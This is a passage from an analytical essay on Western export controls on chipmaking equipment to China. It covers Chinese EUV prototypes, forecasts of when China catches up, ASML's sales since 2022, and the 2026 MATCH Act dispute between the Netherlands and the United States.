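EUV is much further off. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a government-run team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025. The machine fills nearly an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip by that December. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, built it with parts from older ASML machines and from secondhand dealers. Its main weakness is the optics, because the team has struggled to obtain anything like the mirrors that Carl Zeiss of Germany makes for ASML.

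The project's history supports both sides. China began an aggressive drive to recruit chip experts from abroad in 2019, the year the Dutch let ASML's EUV licence lapse, and it offered signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. This suggests that the controls made China hurry. However, three people familiar with the project told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years. They are anonymous, but they had no obvious reason to favour Washington.

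Continued sales might also have helped the project. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines, while a camera at each desk records the work. They would have had much more to study with complete EUV machines from ASML. Wennink's argument includes the urgency that a ban creates but omits what engineers can learn from a machine they are allowed to buy.

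In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a start-up in Shanghai, exhibited a prototype EUV light source, one component of a lithography machine. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reported that 90% of it was domestic by the company's count and that mass production was three to five years away. The company specifies a power of 15 watts, but EconoTimes (2026), in *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*, cautioned that the unit on display may not have been the model with that specification.

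ASML's strongest industrial source produces 600 watts, 40 times as much as Langdao's 15, and the company has shown that 1,000 watts is possible, according to van Gerven (2026), in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*. A weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer. ASML expects 1,000 watts to support 400 to 500 wafers an hour eventually. A crude proportional estimate for 15 watts is six to eight wafers an hour. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, more than Langdao, by another method.

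Chinese institutions also have reasons to publicise such prototypes early. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV researcher at Hanyang University in Seoul, says the announcements may be partly an attempt to convince the United States and its allies that their restrictions are futile. Another Korean professor, Kim Hyung-joon, points to the pressure on state-funded projects to show results. If Ahn is right, Beijing benefits when people in the West believe Wennink's prediction, whether or not it is true.

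### When China might catch up

Low, Turner and Dean, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast when Chinese lithography machines will be in large-scale commercial use. They chose this milestone because printing a few chips in a laboratory is weak evidence of when large-scale use will begin. They assume that China will take about as long to reach that stage as ASML and its customers did.

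One of their methods starts from the best Chinese machine, Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype, which they judge to be roughly where ASML was in 2007. ASML needed another eight years to ship a machine suited to 7 nm chips, and TSMC needed 11 to sell 7 nm chips made with immersion machines. At the same pace, China would reach this stage between 2033 and 2036. Their other method counts from the start of each industry's effort and gives 2032 to 2038. For EUV, the two methods together give 2037 to 2044.

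The obvious weakness of this calculation is that it rests on ASML's history alone. China could be faster than ASML because it already knows which approach works. ASML, for example, tried xenon in its light source before settling on tin. China could also be slower, because it has no equivalent of Zeiss or TSMC, which ASML relied on. Low and colleagues discuss both possibilities but leave them out of the calculation.

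Other forecasters give earlier dates, partly because they are predicting something easier.

| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| People close to the Shenzhen project, December 2025 | No date | Working chips from the prototype by 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully domestic machines by 2030 | "Pre-commercial" machines by 2030 |
| Low and colleagues, June 2026 | 7 nm-capable machines in large-scale use, 2032–2038 | 5 nm-capable machines in large-scale use, 2037–2044 |
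| The bank UBS, September 2026 | High-volume production, 2028–2031 | Unlikely before about 2036 |

Patel and Low's team may barely disagree about EUV. ASML had arguably pre-commercial machines from 2006, but chipmakers didn't use them in commercial production until 2019. A Chinese machine at that stage in 2030 would be consistent with large-scale use in the 2040s. Their forecasts differ more on immersion DUV. Patel expects fully domestic machines at least two years before Low's team expects large-scale use at 7 nm. UBS could be right about high-volume production even if the machines were suitable only for 28 nm chips.

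The July news should not change these dates much. Low's team already knew that Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production in 2027, and they expected the machine to resemble the NXT:1950i, which they date to 2009. If Aishengna's 2026 machine is that good, China is a year ahead of their assumption, and the same calculation gives 2032 to 2035 instead of 2033 to 2036. Even that estimate is generous, since nobody outside the project has seen test results. Tom's Hardware was still citing the June forecast after the news broke. UBS made its forecast in September, after the July reports, and still did not expect Chinese EUV machines within a decade.

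None of these forecasts measures the effect of the controls, because none also gives a date for the case where ASML kept selling to China. Low's team considered both 2015 and 2021 as the start of serious Chinese EUV development, and chose 2021 mainly because Huawei took a central role after losing access to TSMC. This hints that the controls sped up China's work, but nobody knows how much later China would have started without that push.

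### What it would take for the controls to backfire

A hypothetical example shows how much China would have to gain later to make up for what it loses under the controls in the meantime. Suppose China can make 10 units of chips a year with imported machines and 3 without them, and that the controls lead it to develop its own machines, which bring it back to 10 units after ten years.

The controls deny China 7 units a year for ten years, or 70 in total. After that it makes 10 a year, as many as it would have had if it had kept importing. On this measure, the controls backfire only if China's early independence later gives it more than 70 units it would not otherwise have had.

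The early controls could turn out to be a mistake if the West would have stopped selling later anyway, perhaps during a war over Taiwan. If China still relied on imports at that point, it would drop from 10 units a year to 3, but if it had its own machines, it would lose nothing. The early controls would be a mistake only if China, still relying on imports, would have stayed at 3 units a year for more than ten years after that later cutoff.

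Suppose China would have had good machines of its own by year 15 without any controls. A cutoff at the end of year 10 would then deprive it of 7 units a year for five years, or 35, which is half of what the controls denied. The more determined Beijing was from the start, the less the controls can have sped it up, and the less likely they are to backfire in this way. Someone who expects the next decade to be decisive for AI might also count a later unit as worth half a present one, and the later cutoff would then have to last more than 20 years to outweigh what the controls denied.

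The example favours Wennink most if the controls leak. Suppose stockpiled machines and permitted sales let China keep making 8 units a year, but the threat of tighter controls still leads it to build its own machines within ten years. The controls then deny China only 20 units, whereas a complete cutoff later would have denied it 7 a year, exceeding that total within three years. Allen similarly warns that half measures bring nearly all the drawbacks of an aggressive policy and comparatively few of its benefits. He concludes that the United States and its allies should make China's task as expensive and complicated as possible. Someone who doubts that the allies will ever agree on complete controls could use the same reasoning to argue for selling more.

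## What the controls cost ASML, other toolmakers and the alliance

The loss Wennink feared would build up over many years. A toolmaker that loses Chinese customers has less revenue to spend on research. Chinese toolmakers win those customers and improve their machines as a result. Once the machines are good enough, Chinese chipmakers have little reason to go back to foreign suppliers, even if governments lift the controls.

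### Wennink's figures and his complaint about American firms

In April 2021, Wennink said that the United States would probably lose $80 billion to $100 billion in sales and 125,000 jobs if its chip business with China ended completely. Bloomberg reported that he was citing US Commerce Department estimates, but did not name a document.

These figures concern much more than lithography. The sales figure is roughly four times ASML's total 2022 revenue, and it covers American firms, which sell China far more chips than chipmaking machines. No government has imposed a complete break. The estimate is better read as an upper limit on what the United States could lose than as the cost of withholding Dutch machines.

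In December 2022, Wennink complained that the EUV ban had helped American toolmakers, which, as van Gerven noted, sell most of the extra machines that multipatterning needs. Wennink also told NRC that China accounted for 15% of ASML's sales, while at American toolmakers "it is 25 or sometimes more than 30%", in Reuters' translation.

The mechanism is sound, but the comparison doesn't show how much the American firms gained from it. ASML's percentage was low partly because it sold its most expensive machines only outside China. Multipatterning also takes more exposures, so ASML recovered some of the lost business by selling immersion machines. CSIS found that the three largest American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016, three years before the Dutch let the EUV licence lapse.

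### ASML's sales since 2022

ASML's sales rose after the controls tightened. In the table below, the totals and percentages up to 2024 come from the company's annual accounts, and those for 2025 come from IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

| Year | Total revenue | China's share | Revenue from China | Revenue from elsewhere |
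|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €21.2 billion | 14% | €2.9 billion | €18.3 billion |
| 2023 | €27.6 billion | 26% | €7.3 billion | €20.3 billion |
| 2024 | €28.3 billion | 36% | €10.2 billion | €18.1 billion |
| 2025 | €32.7 billion | 33% | €10.8 billion | €21.9 billion |

The 33% figure for 2025 is probably a little too high. It looks like China's share of machine sales, which ASML usually publishes and which excludes servicing.

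By 2024 Wennink's comparison with the American firms was out of date, because ASML depended on China more than he had said those firms did. ASML's research spending rose from about €3.3 billion in 2022 to €4.3 billion in 2024. So far, the controls have not reduced the company's revenue or research budget.

Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, told investors on an earnings call in July 2024 that ASML forecasts sales from worldwide demand for wafers, regardless of which country makes them. "We don't have a specific China element in our models," he said. By this reasoning, if China cannot buy advanced machines, chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States will buy them instead. Gregory Allen, who quotes Dassen in the CSIS report, concludes that the controls moved demand to other countries without reducing the total much.

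ASML's figures for 2022 to 2024 don't really support that. Revenue from outside China was slightly lower in 2024 than in 2022, so China accounted for all of its growth. Much of that growth was stockpiling ahead of the rules. Business did not move to other countries in those two years, though it may have started to in 2025, when AI companies were spending heavily on new chips.

Dassen's reasoning also depends on ASML having almost no competition. If a factory in China prints its wafers on a Chinese machine, ASML loses the sale however strong world demand is. Wennink was predicting such losses, so a forecast based on worldwide wafer demand cannot refute him.

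For the same reason, strong sales today are weak evidence about his long-run claim. Stockpiling brings orders forward and makes the early years of a control look better than they are. Chinese firms had no immersion machine to sell during this period, so they could not have taken the market yet, whether Wennink was right or wrong. A real test would be whether Chinese chipmakers choose domestic machines over ASML machines they can still legally buy.

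*ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, a Global Times article (Zhang, 2026), reports that ASML now expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026. This is not yet a sign that Chinese machines are replacing ASML's, because Shanghai Aishengna planned to build only about five that year. Chinese chipmakers are more likely working through the machines they have already bought, while EUV sales elsewhere reduce China's percentage. Even if ASML's total revenue only matched 2025's, 20% would be about €6.5 billion, more than double its 2022 revenue from China. ASML's current chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects new Chinese factories to support demand in 2027 and beyond.

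Losing all €6.5 billion would hurt ASML but not cripple it. The company spends roughly 15% of its revenue on research. At that rate, the loss would cut its research budget by about €1 billion a year, though ASML could avoid some of the cut by accepting lower profits. Allen argues that the research money Western firms earn in China matters less than what Chinese engineers learn from the machines. That argument is more convincing for ASML, given its lead, than for makers of etching and deposition tools, whose Chinese rivals are close behind.

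### American tools made outside America

The clearest loss so far has been in American factory work. CSIS divided the Chinese equipment sales of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the three largest American toolmakers, by all US exports of chipmaking machines to China. A ratio near 1 means that the companies ship almost everything from the United States. The ratio was 1.1 in 2016, 1.5 in 2020, 1.6 in 2021 and 3.1 in 2024. If the three firms made all of those exports, the share of their Chinese sales shipped from the United States fell from about 63% in 2021 to 32% in 2024.

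The early American rules gave American toolmakers a reason to manufacture abroad, because the rules mostly covered goods shipped from the United States. KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, told investors in 2020 that a new rule would affect tools from the company's California plant. KLA also had plants in Israel and Singapore. KLA and Applied Materials have since committed to major expansions in Singapore, and Lam has built its largest factory in Malaysia. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese customers had begun to require toolmakers to ship from outside the United States and keep American citizens out of their supply chains.

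The controls probably played a large part in the shift, given its timing and Wallace's remark, but they don't explain all of it. The ratio was already rising before 2020, and companies also have other reasons to build in Singapore and Malaysia. The shift is the best support for Wennink's warning about American jobs, although it didn't happen the way he described, because the companies kept their Chinese sales and moved the work.

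Allen blames rules that cover only exports from the United States, because a company can avoid them by moving abroad. He proposes extending American controls to products made in other countries with American technology. That would also bring ASML under American law, which is what the Dutch government objects to in the MATCH Act.

### What the MATCH Act would do

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the House and Senate on 2 April 2026. Its sponsors include John Moolenaar and the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. It would also cover more of ASML's DUV machines and end the servicing of machines already in China, including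 spare parts and software updates.

IO+ says that Washington "could" extend its own rules to foreign machines if the allies did not comply. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites the bill's Senate sponsors, who say the Commerce Department would have to do so. The difference matters to The Hague because a president has much less room to bargain over a mandatory power than an optional one.

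Estimates of the cost to ASML vary widely. The usual figure for its service revenue in China is $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, while IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales is at risk. In November, IO+ reported Dassen's warning that a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%. Based on 2025 revenue, the revenue loss would be €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion, at least three times the usual figure for servicing. Dassen's percentages make more sense as the cost of the whole bill, or if he assumed that Chinese customers would stop buying machines nobody could maintain.

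Advocates of the bill argue that the existing controls are too weak, since Chinese chipmakers can still make Huawei's AI chips on immersion machines. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group quoted by IO+, considers DUV lithography the easiest link in that supply chain for outsiders to control. Moolenaar told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that China would use ASML's machines to develop a domestic industry, which would "ultimately push ASML and others out of the market".

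Wennink also predicted that China would replace ASML, but he blamed the restrictions on selling it machines, whereas Moolenaar blames the sales themselves. If Beijing is determined to have its own toolmakers either way, as its 2015 targets suggest, ASML will eventually lose much of the Chinese market. The controls then cost ASML only the sales it would have made before that happened, which are worth much less than keeping the market permanently.

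Dassen replied to the bill's supporters in October 2026 with Wennink's argument, telling reporters that the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology. According to Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026), he also said that the technology was already 11 years old, that China was importing considerable quantities of 3 nm and 4 nm chips anyway, and that a ban could lead Chinese firms to illegally copy Western technology sooner.

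The argument about the machines' age is weak, since SMIC has used old immersion models to make 7 nm chips. The point about imports, which repeats Wennink's charge of inconsistency, is better. It became stronger when Washington let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds, though the case for restricting machines more tightly than chips is still sound.

ASML has an obvious commercial interest. It tells investors that the location of factories hardly matters to its sales, and tells legislators that losing China would do harm. Both can be true if the first is about the next few years and the second is about a future Chinese competitor, but each suits its audience. The other side has commercial interests too. The bill's Senate sponsors presented it as a way to level the playing field for American technology companies, which already face tighter rules than ASML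 does. These interests don't settle whether Dassen is right about Chinese toolmakers.

### Why servicing matters to both sides

Chinese chipmakers have already bought so many immersion machines that a ban on new sales would take years to have much effect. IO+ reports that the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC have enough to expand for three years. A servicing ban would affect the machines already in use, which are thought to number more than 300. Without ASML's maintenance, IO+ says, yields at Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. It gives no source for that estimate, and much would depend on how many spare parts the factories have stored. By July 2024, toolmakers were telling investors that Chinese customers had bought both machines and parts before they needed them.

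Toolmakers' engineers keep Chinese factories productive by repairing machines and training customers to get the most out of them. This gives advocates of the controls a good reason to want servicing stopped.

Supplying parts and software also keeps the factories dependent on ASML. Chinese chipmakers have less need to learn to do without them, and Western governments have something they can threaten to withdraw in a crisis, though they can only use that threat once. As critics of the bill warn, a ban would give Chinese engineers a strong reason to take apart and copy the machines they own, but a chipmaker with a factory to run can't dismantle many of them. China is presumably studying some of the machines already, so a ban would speed up this work more than start it.

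A servicing ban might limit China's AI chip production less than its supporters hope. The rough calculation earlier suggests that fewer than ten immersion machines could print the logic dies for Huawei's 2026 target. With some 300 machines in the country, Chinese firms could keep the ones making AI chips running by taking parts from those that make ordinary chips. But multipatterning needs very accurate overlay, so poor maintenance would affect the machines making 7 nm chips first, and spare parts may not fix problems that require ASML's software or engineers. The ban would probably hurt China's production of ordinary chips badly, but its effect on AI chips is much harder to predict.

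The 150-day period is another weakness because, unless governments stopped shipments at once, it would give Chinese buyers five more months to order machines and parts. At the 2024 rate of about 90 immersion machines a year, they could receive about 37 more in that time.

### The Dutch response and the vote in Congress

By June 2026, Dutch ministers were in Washington lobbying against the bill. *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026) reported that this was their second such visit in a short time. In November the foreign ministry told POLITICO that measures reaching beyond a country's borders were "unacceptable between partners". The Dutch government says it already has strict controls and wants to keep deciding on licences case by case.

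This objection is mainly about who decides, and it would stand even if the controls worked perfectly. The Dutch parliament went further in a letter to Congress, arguing that the bill could backfire by undermining the technological advantage Washington wants to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

On 2 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026). Xinhua's *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (2026) reported that he planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami later that month. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export controls together. By 5 December Jetten had also announced a direct appeal to Congress,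 according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

Any damage to the alliance would be hard to measure in euros. Washington has relied on Dutch cooperation since 2019, when its own rules could not stop the EUV sale. If it now compels the Dutch, it may get tighter controls on ASML but less help with future restrictions. Advocates can answer that years of negotiation gave Chinese buyers time to stockpile. ASML could also face conflicting legal demands, because decrees China adopted in 2026 allow it to heavily penalise foreign companies that break a contract in order to obey another country's sanctions. IO+ adds that Beijing may respond by limiting exports of critical raw materials to Europe and the United States.

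As of 5 December 2026 the MATCH Act was not law. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that it was one of at least four chip-export bills legislators were pushing in November, after a spy scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive had increased support for tighter rules. Republicans wanted to attach new chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for that bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quoted Politico.

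Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) predicted a vote in mid-December and gave the MATCH Act almost no chance of failing while it remained tied to the defence bill. That may be too confident, because the defence bill had unusual difficulty getting through Congress that year. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that the House passed it by only 216 votes to 212 in July, a week after Democrats had blocked the Senate's version. Negotiators could also drop the MATCH Act or soften its terms before a final vote.
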